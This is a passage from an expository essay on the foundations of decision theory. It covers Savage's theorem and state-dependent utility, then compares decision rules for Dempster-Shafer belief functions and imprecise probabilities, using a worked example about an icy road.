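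Savage's third postulate, that tastes don't depend on the state, doesn't exclude the second observer's description. It only stops her from reversing a preference between two outcomes when she learns the state. Doubling every utility when the road is icy changes how much she cares about the outcomes but not how she ranks them. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by the economist Edi Karni that Savage's postulates also support state-dependent utilities. The theorem's probability is unique only if we assume that her utility function is the same in every state, and her preferences can't show that it is.

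The economist Robert Aumann raised this with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), which Jacques Drèze printed years later as an appendix to a chapter of his own. Aumann imagined a man whose beloved wife faces an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose either $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He may well prefer the first bet, because the money would mean little to him if she died. By Savage's definition he therefore thinks her survival more probable than heads, although he actually thinks they are equally likely.

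Savage granted that the difficulty was real. He answered by separating outcomes from states more thoroughly, and he was willing to imagine that the wife dies medically and still comes back to her husband in good health. If "wife healthy, $100 richer" is an outcome, the husband can value it equally in both states. But nobody can offer him an act that yields it in the state where she dies. His preference about such an act would be an answer to a thought experiment, not one of the choices that were supposed to reveal his beliefs.

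It doesn't take a tragedy to produce the problem. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example with two currencies. There are three states, in which a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. A person is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of these states. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, each state has probability 1/3. But the tickets can equally well be described as paying 100, 125 and 150 yen. If it is the yen that is worth the same in every state, her indifference means that

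100 · p₁ = 125 · p₂ = 150 · p₃

and the probabilities are about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Dollars and yen can't both have constant value when the exchange rate varies, and her choices don't reveal which of them does, if either.

### What would separate belief from value

Suppose the hearer pays at most £0.10 for a ticket worth £1 if the road is icy, and that a pound is worth twice as much to her on an icy day, when she may need a taxi. The price shows that a pound on an icy day counts for one ninth as much in her decisions as a pound on a clear day. That ratio is her odds of ice multiplied by two, so her odds are 1 to 18 and her probability of ice is 1/19, or about 0.05. The observer could make this correction if he knew the factor of two.

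Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to get such information from hypothetical preferences. The observer asks the hearer to suppose that the chance of ice is exactly one half, and then to rank bets. If she is indifferent between £10 on an icy day and £20 on a clear one, a pound is worth twice as much to her on an icy day. The method assumes that the supposition changes her probabilities but not her utilities. It also relies on what she says, since the observer cannot actually give the road a 50% chance of ice.

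Other theories start from preferences conditional on events. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) points out that several researchers had worked out such theories slightly before Aumann wrote to Savage. Some of these theories let a person compare one act given one event with another act given a different event, such as taking the train given ice with driving given a clear road. That comparison relates the value of outcomes in different states, but again she can't choose which event she gets. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also uses hypothetical conditional preferences. Its main condition is that if a person would prefer one option to another given each of two incompatible events, she also prefers it given that one or the other has happened. A probability and a state-dependent utility then represent her preferences. But comparisons within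 one event at a time can't fix how large a pound's value on ice is relative to its value on a clear day, because the rescaling used above leaves these comparisons unchanged.

Drèze looked for data in what people do when they can influence the state. Suppose the hearer could grit the road herself. If she stood to win £30 on ice, she might no longer care whether the road was icy or clear, so an icy day with £30 would be worth as much to her as a clear day with nothing. If £40 on ice also balanced £20 on a clear day, an extra £10 on ice would be worth an extra £20 on a clear day, which would give the observer his factor of two. These are real choices, but the method needs a state that she can affect, so it wouldn't work for the exchange rate.

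### Whether "as if" establishes belief

Even when an outcome has the same value in every state, Savage's theorem shows only that a single *probability* fits a person's choices if she maximises expected utility. Numbers that are not probabilities can produce the same choices with a different decision rule. The philosopher Lyle Zynda illustrated this in 2000 with a scale of belief from 1 to 10, which multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1. On this scale, a driver with probability 0.1 for ice has a degree of belief of 1.9 in "icy" and 9.1 in "clear". These add up to 11, but her degree of belief in "icy or clear", which is certain, is 10. If her decision rule subtracts 1 from each degree and divides by 9 before weighting the utilities, she makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian.

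Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a stranger function, f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, which ranges from −1 for impossible events to infinity for certain ones. The driver's degrees of belief are then about −0.89 for ice and 8 for "clear". The function violates all the axioms of probability, but it ranks events in the same order as p, and a suitable rule recovers the same choices.

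Zynda treated these as the same beliefs on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. He accepted that only the features common to all such descriptions are real, which leaves little more than the order in which a person ranks events. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because it would then make no sense to say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. They also argue that the size of a difference in belief helps to explain behaviour. For example, people decide immediately whether to stake a prize on an arithmetical truth or on an absurdity, but they hesitate between two absurdities.

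An ordering is still enough to distinguish probability from some of its rivals. Suppose a belief function puts weight 0.3 on "dry" and 0.7 on "wet or icy", without dividing the 0.7 between "wet" and "icy". "Dry" has more belief than "icy", 0.3 against 0. Adding "wet" to both reverses the order, because "dry or wet" has belief 0.3 and "icy or wet" has 0.7. No probability, or order-preserving rescaling of one, allows this reversal.

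Meacham and Weisberg mainly object that a description can fit a person's preferences without describing her mind. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head and acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences stay as they were. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain act would put her there, but he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his beliefs or desires. One could reply that such a mind is psychologically impossible, but that is a claim about psychology and would need its own evidence.

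Most people's preferences violate the postulates. Meacham and Weisberg mention shoppers who will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Defining degrees of belief as whatever numbers the theorem assigns avoids this evidence, but it leaves most people with no degrees of belief. It also makes it pointless to recommend maximising expected utility, because anyone who has degrees of belief then does so by definition. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead suggests first justifying probabilities as degrees of belief without reference to action, and then using them to derive norms for preference.

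In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek approached the same gap from the side of belief. They described a Zen monk who has opinions about many things but is indifferent between all outcomes. No bet attracts him, so his choices reveal nothing about his degrees of belief, though he seems to have them. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, complains that philosophers now often use such cases to dismiss the link between belief and preference out of hand. The monk does show that a particular person can have beliefs without preferences. It is harder to conclude that belief in general has nothing to do with choice, since a state may count as a belief because of how it typically affects choice, even if it doesn't affect his.

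This suggests a defence of the probabilistic reading. The driver with the 1-to-10 scale needs a decision rule that first undoes the scale, and the extra step predicts nothing new. An observer explaining her behaviour therefore has good reason to prefer the simpler account, as a physicist would. But the simplest description of the bets made by Aumann's husband is false. It gives $100 the same utility whether or not his wife survives, and puts the probability of her survival above one half. To discover that it is false, the observer has to look at other effects of belief, such as the husband's fear or what he tells his children. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper, likewise allows that some representations are psychologically equivalent even though they describe degrees of belief very differently, while others yield the same preferences without being equivalent.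 Explanation can therefore favour one reading over another, but it does so using evidence that a test based only on decisions leaves out.

### Small worlds

The observer must also decide how finely to divide the states. Savage used "small world" for a description simple enough to work with and "grand world" for one that leaves out nothing relevant. In a small world, an outcome is itself a gamble, because its value depends on facts that the description omits.

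Suppose the hearer's probability of ice is 0.2. The observer doesn't know this and offers her bets with taxi vouchers as prizes, distinguishing only "icy" and "clear". She expects taxis to run on every clear day but on only half of the icy ones, and a voucher is worthless without a taxi. A voucher she wins if the road is icy is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of a ride to her, and one she wins if it is clear is worth 0.8. She bets as if "clear" were eight times as likely as "icy", so the observer infers a probability of ice of 1/9. He can't detect the error from her bets, because a bet on ice loses half its value whether the prize is one voucher or ten.

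He then divides "icy" into "icy with taxis" and "icy without taxis", takes rides as the prizes instead of vouchers, and infers 0.2. The dividing line of 7/60 lies between this figure and the earlier one, so he would predict from the coarse description that she will drive and from the finer one that she will take the train. But the finer description includes an act that gives her a taxi ride when no taxis are running, which is as hard to offer as the recovery of the dead wife in Aumann's example.

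Savage saw this problem in 1954, when he showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. He thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled in practice, but he had no usable test for the problem and took that as a reason for caution. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice*, he wrote to Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the trouble with state-independent utilities. The two problems have the same algebra, because the omitted facts about taxis make a voucher's value depend on the road.

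How far to refine the description is partly a practical matter, because no one can list everything that might affect the value of a taxi ride. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and criticises modern Bayesians for treating it as the rational way to choose everywhere. If Savage was right, the theory is safest when the description is small, but the facts that a small description omits can distort the probabilities.

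### Preferences that people make up as they go

The discussion so far has assumed that the hearer has preferences for the observer to interpret. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer doubts that people usually have ready-made preferences. He holds that they construct their preferences and probabilities as they deliberate, along with the small world. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. As with Fred's report, another argument may fit the evidence better.

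Experiments on preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in the early 1970s, give this view some support. Many people who choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win ask a higher price for the second bet when they have to sell. The choice and the price should reveal the same preference, but they reveal opposite ones. In the doctoral dissertation *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim also argues that people construct the beliefs and preferences they deliberate with case by case, and that the results depend on which possibilities they have specified. Kim distinguishes these from a stable set of background attitudes, which people do not construct anew in each case.

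A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that people who have to construct their preferences should construct coherent ones. But there may be more than one coherent way to do so, as there may be for a client who revises incoherent preferences. If the hearer had no settled view about ice before the observer asked for her price, his question partly produced the probability he calculates.

### Fixing the Bayesian side of the match

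Before another calculus can be matched with probability, as Wise and Henrion wanted, someone must settle which outcomes have equal value in every state, how finely to divide the states, and that the Bayesian chooses by expected utility. In the road example, the table of utilities stipulates most of this. An experimenter who gives every calculus the same table can properly report that one of them matches a probability of ice of 0.1, but only relative to that table.

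Savage's theorem also cannot show that a system should use additive numbers internally. Meacham and Weisberg say that the theorem is useless for deciding between theories based on additive measures and theories based on measures like Shafer's, because any theory with a decision rule consistent with the postulates lets an agent act as they require. A program could store belief functions, convert them to probabilities whenever it had to choose, and satisfy the postulates in each decision as well as a Bayesian program would.

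The conventions do the most harm when someone measures a number in one problem and uses it in another, as the builders of an expert system do whenever they combine a specialist's degrees of belief with somebody else's utilities. Suppose a local driver will pay £0.10 for the £1 ticket on ice, and a pound is worth twice as much to her on icy days. The hearer takes 0.1 as the probability of ice and applies it to the hearer's own utility table, which gives driving an expected utility of 4. The driver's actual probability is 1/19, which would give driving about 6.8. If the train has utility 5, the hearer takes the train, although driving would have the higher expected utility under the driver's actual probability.

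## What decisions follow from a belief function?

Shafer's 1976 book gave no decision rule for belief functions, but researchers have since proposed about a dozen, which Denœux reviews. All of them reduce to expected utility when all the weight is on single states, and they differ only in how they treat weight that the evidence does not assign to a single state.

In the road example, Fred's report puts 0.8 of the weight on "clear", and this contributes 8 to the value of driving. The other 0.2 is on "clear or icy", where driving yields either 10 or −50 and the evidence favours neither. If x is the utility of that unresolved prospect, driving is worth 8 + 0.2x, which beats the train if x is above −25. The main rules give these results:

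| Rule | Value of "10 or −50" | Value of driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expected utility | −50 | −2 | Train |
| Upper expected utility | 10 | 10 | Drive |
| Hurwicz mixture, weight α on the worst case | 10 − 60α | 10 − 12α | Drive if α is below 7/12 |
| Pignistic probability | −20 | 4 | Drive |
| Plausibility transformation | No fixed value | 0 | Train |

### Worst cases, best cases and mixtures

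Let m(A) be the weight on a set of states A. The lower and upper expected utilities of an act f are

Lower EU(f) = Σ m(A) · (lowest u(f, s) for s in A)

Upper EU(f) = Σ m(A) · (highest u(f, s) for s in A)

The lower figure, −2, is the lowest expected utility that driving has under any probability distribution within the belief function's bounds. Choosing by it therefore amounts to applying Γ-maximin, a rule for sets of probabilities, to all those distributions. This makes sense against an opponent, but here the uncertainty is about the weather. With no evidence about the road, the hearer would accept a sure −49 rather than drive. If she chose by the upper figure instead, she would turn down a sure 9 to drive.

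The Hurwicz mixture, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed for choices made in complete ignorance, gives weight α to the lower expected utility and 1 − α to the upper one. Strat explains the weights with a carnival wheel of ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10, one pays $20, and the last is hidden. A spin is worth between $5.50 and $7.40, so the player can't tell from this range alone whether to pay a $6 fee. Strat therefore introduces ρ, the probability that a friend of the player, rather than the man running the stall, chose the hidden amount. The spin is then worth 5.50 + 1.90ρ dollars, and the player should pay if ρ is above about 0.26. Strat thinks it wise to set ρ to zero at a carnival. In the road example, ρ is 1 − α, and the hearer drives if ρ is above 5/12.

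This story fits the carnival better than the road, because whoever labelled the hidden sector knew what players would hope for, while ice doesn't depend on what the hearer has at stake. With ρ at 0.3, she values a ticket that pays 1 if the road is icy at 0.06, and a ticket that pays 1 if it is clear at 0.86. The first value implies that the probability of ice is 0.06, and the second implies that it is 0.14. So ρ may be a probability, as Strat says, but it doesn't give the hearer one probability of ice to use in all her decisions. Strat says that using the same ρ for every choice needs further study, and he allows a different ρ for each source of ignorance.

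Meanwhile, in the late 1980s, the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray found a deeper justification by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to prospects whose uncertainty takes the form of a belief function. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and a preference between two prospects must stay the same when each is mixed, with the same known probability, with the same third prospect. These axioms imply that an act's value is Σ m(A) · U(A), where U(A) is the value of a prospect when we know only that its outcome is one of those the act can yield in A.

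On its own this leaves too much open, because the chooser needs a separate value for every set of outcomes. Jaffray added an axiom of dominance: if one set has at least as good a worst outcome and at least as good a best outcome as another, the chooser must not prefer the other. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, illustrate the reasoning with four acts. The chooser knows nothing about which state holds, and the payoffs are in dollars:

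| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Act C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Act D | 0 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Acts A and C can both yield 0, 1 or 1,000, while B and D can both yield 0, 999 or 1,000. Suppose that a chooser in complete ignorance cares only about which outcomes are possible. A is at least as good as B in every state, so the set containing 1 must be at least as good as the set containing 999. But D is at least as good as C in every state, so the set containing 999 must also be at least as good as the set containing 1. The chooser must therefore be indifferent between the two sets, and only the worst and best outcomes can matter. The weight on the worst outcome may still depend on what the worst and best outcomes are. The Hurwicz mixture is the special case in which this weight is constant.

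Ronald Yager's version of minimax regret doesn't fit Jaffray's formula. It multiplies each set's weight by the act's largest regret within the set. The train scores 7, which is lower than driving's 0.2 × 53 = 10.6, so the hearer takes the train. The weakness of minimising regret is that adding an act she would never choose can change her decision. Denœux's investor minimises regret by buying the second stock, but switches to the fourth, which was already on the list, when another stock is added.

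### Smets's two levels

Dempster's foreword to Shafer's book had suggested a different approach, in which a statistician must be ready to upgrade vaguer beliefs "into precisely additive probabilities" when it is time to decide. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets 2013, first printed in 1990) turns this into a theory with two levels. A person holds beliefs at the credal level, where they may take the form of a belief function. At the pignistic level (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet), the person converts them into a probability and maximises expected utility. Smets accepts the Bayesian argument that coherent bets require probabilities, but denies that beliefs must be probabilities when no decision is due.

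The conversion divides each set's weight equally among its states:

P(s) = Σ m(A) / |A|

with the sum running over the sets A that contain s, and |A| the number of states in A. After Fred's report, ice gets half of 0.2. The result of 0.1 is what a Bayesian would reach who had thought ice and no ice equally likely and expected Fred's careless remarks to be right half the time.

This rule suits Wise and Henrion's purpose because, as long as the evidence and the list of states stay fixed, the hearer chooses exactly as a Bayesian whose probability of ice is 0.1 would. Someone with records showing ice on one such morning in ten would make the same choices, so these decisions can't show whether the probability came from good statistics or from Fred's partly reliable word. Smets keeps the belief function because it matters when new evidence arrives. Updating it and then converting it to a probability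 usually gives a different result from converting first and then updating.

Smets claims that equal division is the only acceptable conversion. The proof relies mainly on a premise about mixtures. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two roads the hearer takes. Fred has said that the first is clear, and she has no evidence about the second. If she converts the two belief functions separately, she gets probabilities of ice of 0.1 and 0.5, which average to 0.3. If she averages the belief functions first, she has 0.4 on "clear" and 0.6 uncommitted, and half of 0.6 is also 0.3. Smets requires the two procedures to agree for any belief functions and any bias of the coin, which makes the conversion linear. He also requires that relabelling the states make no difference, that an impossible state receive probability zero, and that a belief function which is already a probability stay unchanged.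 Equal division is the only conversion that meets all these requirements.

According to Denœux, few researchers found linearity compelling when Smets simply assumed it. Smets later derived it from expected utility, but Denœux calls that argument complex and in need of re-examination, and Denœux and Shenoy find it unconvincing. Still, linearity is hard to reject in a case like the coin for anyone who must bet by probabilities. The laws of probability require averaging 0.1 and 0.5, and the usual rules for belief functions also average the weights when a known chance selects between them.

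But linearity excludes little. Lower expected utility also satisfies it. Driving is worth −2 on Fred's road and −50 on the other, and the averaged belief function gives −26, the average of the two. Smets excludes that rule by assuming from the start that a person must bet by a single probability. A hearer who always assigned three quarters of any uncommitted weight to ice would also satisfy linearity. After Fred's report she would put the probability of ice at 0.15 and take the train. Only the relabelling requirement excludes her rule, and she may have good reason to treat "icy" and "clear" differently, such as the time of year.

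Smets argued that using probabilities at the betting level protects people from Dutch books, but in 1998 Paul Snow disputed that the two-level model gives this protection. Smets submitted a reply, which the journal never published, and Denœux thinks the exchange is worth re-examining.

### Equal shares among which states?

If the hearer replaces "icy" with two states, "black ice" and "visible ice", Fred's uncommitted 0.2 covers three states, two of them icy, and the probability of ice rises to about 0.13. Driving is then worth 2, so she takes the train. If she instead divides "clear" into "wet" and "dry", the probability of ice falls to about 0.07 and driving is worth 6. Only her list of states has changed in each case, whereas a Bayesian who divides a state also divides its probability, so the total for ice remains the same.

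Nic Wilson showed in 1993 that the pignistic value of an act can range between its lower and upper expected utilities, depending on how the states are subdivided. The list of states therefore sets the level of caution, even though the pignistic rule has no explicit parameter for it. In the road example, the hearer drives if fewer than 7/12 of the listed states are icy, which is the same threshold as for α in the Hurwicz mixture.

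Smets answered that a person must choose a "betting frame", a list of states for the decision at hand, before converting. Denœux objects that the basis for this choice is often unclear, and that people who apply the rule often overlook the problem. One could use the coarsest list that distinguishes the outcomes of the available acts, which here gives "icy" and "clear". But then offering the hearer a bet on black ice would lengthen the list and could change their choice between driving and taking the train, even if they had no interest in the bet.

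The Hurwicz mixture depends only on the smallest and largest amounts in the list. Strat considers adding $2 to the list of amounts that the hidden sector might contain. Under equal division, the sector's expected value falls from $9.00 to $7.60, while its value under any given ρ stays the same because $2 lies between $1 and $20. Adding $50 would change both values. Strat concludes that both assumptions introduce bias and that neither is better founded.

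The same issue lies behind Jaffray's dominance axiom. Denœux and Shenoy object that a chooser who divides weight equally among the possible outcomes would choose act B, which yields 0, 999 or 1,000, over act A, which yields 0, 1 or 1,000, even though A is never worse. Smets could reply that the weight should be divided equally among states instead. The averages are then 500.25 for A and 499.75 for B, and 749.75 for D and 250.50 for C, so the rule never prefers a dominated act. But it now values A about twice as highly as C, although the chooser knows only that each can yield 0, 1 or 1,000. Anyone who defends equal division has to accept that the number of states in the table matters even in complete ignorance.

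### Plausibilities in place of shares

Another conversion makes each state's probability proportional to its plausibility:

P(s) = Pl(s) / Σ Pl(t)

where the sum runs over all states t. "Clear" has plausibility 1 and "icy" 0.2, so ice gets 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. Driving is then worth 0, and the hearer takes the train. The formula treats plausibilities as if they were likelihoods and the states as equally probable beforehand, which is why it gives the same 1/6 as Heckerman's reading of a certainty factor of 0.8.

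Frans Voorbraak, and later Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy, favoured this transformation because it agrees with Dempster's rule, the theory's method for pooling independent evidence. Each belief function puts weights on sets of states. The rule multiplies each weight in one function by each weight in the other and assigns the product to the states that the two sets share. If the sets share no state, it discards the product, and it rescales the remaining products to sum to 1. Suppose a second informant, as reliable as Fred and independent of him, also says that the road is clear. The pooled weight is then 0.96 on "clear" and 0.04 uncommitted. The plausibility transformation gives odds of 25 to 1 against ice, which is the product of the 5 to 1 odds from each informant. The pignistic odds are 9 to 1 for each informant and 49 to 1 after pooling, whereas multiplying them would give 81 to 1.

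That is a good reason to use the transformation when approximating a belief function by a probabilistic model. Denœux knows of no argument for using it to make decisions, and the example of the two roads is an argument against doing so. Applied to each road separately, the transformation gives ice a probability of 1/6 on Fred's road and 1/2 on the other, which average to 1/3, but converting the averaged belief function gives 0.375. The results are even worse if the hearer lists all four combinations of road and condition and converts them together. The probability that the coin selects Fred's road then also comes out at 0.375, although she knows that the coin is fair.

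### Utilities that are intervals

The rules discussed so far, apart from regret, give each act a single value. A chooser with no definite attitude to ambiguity can instead compare the acts' lower and upper expected utilities, and prefer one act to another only if both of its expected utilities are at least as high and one is higher. Denœux shows that this is equivalent to requiring all Hurwicz choosers to agree, whatever their α. In the road example, Hurwicz choosers don't all agree, because 3 lies between −2 and 10.

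Sometimes, though, the intervals are enough to settle the choice. Strat describes a prospector who can drill for oil at a cost of $70,000. A gusher pays $270,000, a trickle $120,000 and a dry hole nothing. For $10,000 the prospector can first run a test, which comes out red with probability 0.5, yellow with probability 0.2 and green with probability 0.3. Red means the hole is dry, yellow means it is dry or a trickle, and green means it is a trickle or a gusher. Drilling without the test is worth between −$34,000 and $35,000. Testing, and drilling only on green, is worth between $5,000 and $50,000. That plan is better than drilling without the test or walking away, however cautious the prospector is. *On rho in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory* describes a stricter rule, which discards an act only if its upper value is below another act's lower value. That rule would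 eliminate walking away but not drilling without the test.

Denœux and Shenoy build a theory in which the chooser's attitude to ambiguity may be only partly settled. Like Jaffray, they start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, but they use Dempster's rule to reduce gambles over gambles to simple ones, because Jaffray had justified his axioms by reading a belief function as a set of probabilities, which conflicts with that rule. They also drop the assumption that preferences are complete.

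A gamble yields 10 with a known chance and −50 otherwise. Suppose the hearer prefers the unresolved prospect "10 or −50" to this gamble when the chance is at most 40%, prefers the gamble when it is at least 50%, and can't say in between. The prospect is then worth between −26 and −20 to her, and driving is worth between 2.8 and 4. The train is worth 3, so the theory doesn't rank it against driving. If she were sure that the prospect was worth more than −25, she would drive. When every interval is a single point, the theory yields Jaffray's formula, so his result doesn't depend on treating belief functions as sets of probabilities.

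The weakness of such a theory as a guide to action is that it can fail to recommend any choice. It can also require many judgments, up to 24 numbers when there are four possible outcomes. Jaffray's dominance axiom reduces this to 14, and assuming a constant attitude to ambiguity reduces it to four.

### Goals instead of utilities

Shafer's own theory of decision, written in 1982 and published in 2016, builds on his view that people construct their preferences as they deliberate. Because of Savage's problem of small worlds, he thinks no one can ensure that utilities built for a coarse description will agree with those built for a finer one. He proposes that people instead adopt goals. A goal is a set of possible outcomes that a person decides to value whatever else happens.

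An act scores the weight of the goals it achieves minus the weight of those it rules out. Under uncertainty, this becomes

Score(f) = Σ w · [Bel(the goal is met) − Bel(the goal is not met)]

where w is the weight of a goal, the beliefs are those given act f, and the sum runs over all goals. To compare this with the other rules, suppose the hearer wants to arrive safely, with weight 53, and to arrive both safely and early, with weight 7. These weights reproduce the gaps in the original table of utilities. Driving meets both goals on a clear road and neither on an icy one, so it scores 0.8 × 60 = 48. The train meets the first goal and rules out the second, so it scores 53 − 7 = 46. The hearer drives.

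If the belief function is an ordinary probability, the ranking is by expected utility, with each outcome's utility equal to the total weight of the goals it satisfies. Otherwise, for nested goals such as these, the ranking matches the Hurwicz mixture with α at one half. The theory therefore builds in an attitude to ambiguity, and a more cautious hearer would need to change the scoring.

Shafer may well be right about how people come to value things. But declaring that a goal has value whatever else happens doesn't make the omitted facts irrelevant. Arriving early, for example, is worth little if the meeting has been cancelled. Goals avoid the small-worlds problem because the person decides to ignore such facts, and this decision is one more convention to fix before comparing calculi. Denœux and Shenoy find the theory intriguing but think it needs much more development before anyone can apply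 it widely.

### Heckerman's charge

In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, a book about a probabilistic expert system for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, Heckerman (1991) argues that decision theory is the best framework for such systems, partly because of its generality. He argues that the theory of belief functions does not share this advantage because it "lacks a formal theory for decision making", although he acknowledges in the same section that Shafer had suggested a method in 1982.

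This was already out of date as a claim about what existed in 1991. Heckerman defends expected utility with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Jaffray had adapted to belief functions two years earlier. Strat and Smets had also published their proposals by 1991.

Heckerman's second complaint is that most researchers don't believe people *should* act in accordance with the theory. Later work has done less to answer this complaint than the first. Jaffray's axioms and Smets's support different decision rules, which can recommend opposite acts on the same evidence. In his review, Denœux still calls for considerably more work to compare the rules as norms and as practical aids.

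There was also no counterpart to Savage's theorem. Denœux considers a 2018 result by Zhou, Qin and Du the closest so far. If a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, there is a utility function and a unique belief function for which those preferences follow Jaffray's rule. Denœux warns, however, that the axioms are technical and hard to interpret.

Choices about ice alone cannot identify the hearer's belief function. Suppose an observer finds that she values a ticket worth 1 if the road is clear at 0.86, and a ticket worth 1 if it is icy at 0.06. She may have Fred's evidence, with 0.8 on "clear" and 0.2 uncommitted, and put a weight of 0.7 on the worst case. Or she may always assume the worst, and have 0.86 on "clear", 0.06 on "icy" and 0.08 uncommitted. Both descriptions lead to the same choice between any two acts whose outcomes depend only on whether the road is icy. The observer can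 tell them apart only by learning something else about her, such as how she treats ambiguity when he knows what evidence she has.

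## What decisions follow from a set of probabilities?

If a hearer thought ice and no ice equally likely before Fred's report, her probability of ice after it is p = 0.2(1 − q), where q is the chance that a careless remark of Fred's is right. If she knows nothing about q, she can only say that p lies between 0 and 0.2, and she could take that whole range as her credal set. Driving is worth 10 − 60p and the train is worth 3, so driving is better only if p is below 7/60. Her credal set doesn't settle the choice, because it includes probabilities both below and above 7/60.

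### Rules that score each act

Γ-maximin ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the credal set, so under this rule she takes the train, as she did when Fred's report was represented by a belief function.

Minimax regret scores an act by how far it might fall short of the best one. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, compares the act with whichever act has the highest expected utility under the same distribution:

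Regret(f) = max over p of [highest EU of any act under p − EU of f under p]

Regret for driving is greatest when p is 0.2, where driving is worth 5 less than the train. Regret for the train is greatest when p is 0, where the train is worth 7 less than driving. Driving has the smaller maximum regret, so she drives.

A rule with almost the same name reverses this choice. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) measures regret in each state and then averages it under each distribution. Here that gives the same scores as Yager's rule for belief functions, 10.6 for driving and 7 for the train, so she takes the train. This rule compares her act with what she would have done if she had known the weather, while Bradley's compares it with what she would have done knowing only the right probability. From here on, "minimax regret" means Bradley's version.

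### Rules that screen acts

Three other rules return a set of permissible acts, which may contain more than one:

- Interval dominance discards an act if its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest.
- Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley defended in a 1991 book, discards an act if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi put forward in the 1970s, permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

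| Rule | Driving | Train | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Lowest value −2 | Lowest value 3 | Train |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret 5 | Largest regret 7 | Drive |
| Interval dominance | −2 to 10 | 3 | Both |
| Maximality | Better if p < 7/60 | Better if p > 7/60 | Both |
| E-admissibility | Best if p < 7/60 | Best if p > 7/60 | Both |

Interval dominance is the most permissive rule. Suppose the hearer could also drive by a back road, with utility 8 if it is clear and −45 if it is icy. Its expected utility is 8 − 53p, which ranges from −2.6 to 8. This range overlaps the main road's, so interval dominance keeps the back road. But the main road is better by 2 − 7p, which is at least 0.6 for every p in the set, so maximality discards the back road. The rules differ because interval dominance compares the main road when p is 0.2 with the back road when p is 0, while maximality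 compares them at the same p.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves how the rules are related when the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Every E-admissible act is maximal, because no rival can beat an act under every distribution if that act is best under one. Every maximal act survives interval dominance. Acts picked by Γ-maximin or minimax regret are always maximal but need not be E-admissible. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin picks one bet, E-admissibility permits three others, maximality permits all four of these, and interval dominance permits five.

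As better information shrinks the credal set, the screening rules permit the same acts or fewer. Γ-maximin usually picks a single act however large the set is, so the choice doesn't show how much the chooser knows. If the hearer learned that p was at most 0.1, driving would be worth at least 4 and all five rules would select only driving.

### A sure option that is never the best

Maximality and E-admissibility can't disagree when there are only two acts. A three-act example adapted from Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, separates them. The probability of an event A lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the chooser can bet on A, bet against A, or take a sure 0.45:

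| Option | Expected utility if P(A) = p | Range | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A happens | p | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 if A doesn't happen | 1 − p | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sure 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The sure option is better than the bet on A if p is below 0.45, and better than the bet against A if p is above 0.55. Neither bet beats it under every distribution, so maximality permits all three options. But under each distribution, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so the sure option is never the best and E-admissibility forbids it.

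Γ-maximin and minimax regret both require choosing the sure option of 0.45. This is a problem for Wise and Henrion's plan to match calculi to probabilities, because no Bayesian would choose that option, whatever probability they gave to A.

### Choosing at random

The disagreement disappears if the chooser can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. The toss is worth ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 under every distribution, so maximality now rules out the sure 0.45. Walley proved that the two rules always permit the same acts if the credal set is closed and every random mixture of the acts is available. Randomising can also change the choice under the other rules. In the road example, the hearer would drive with probability 7/12 under minimax regret, which reduces her largest regret from 5 to about 2.9, but she would still take the train under Γ-maximin.

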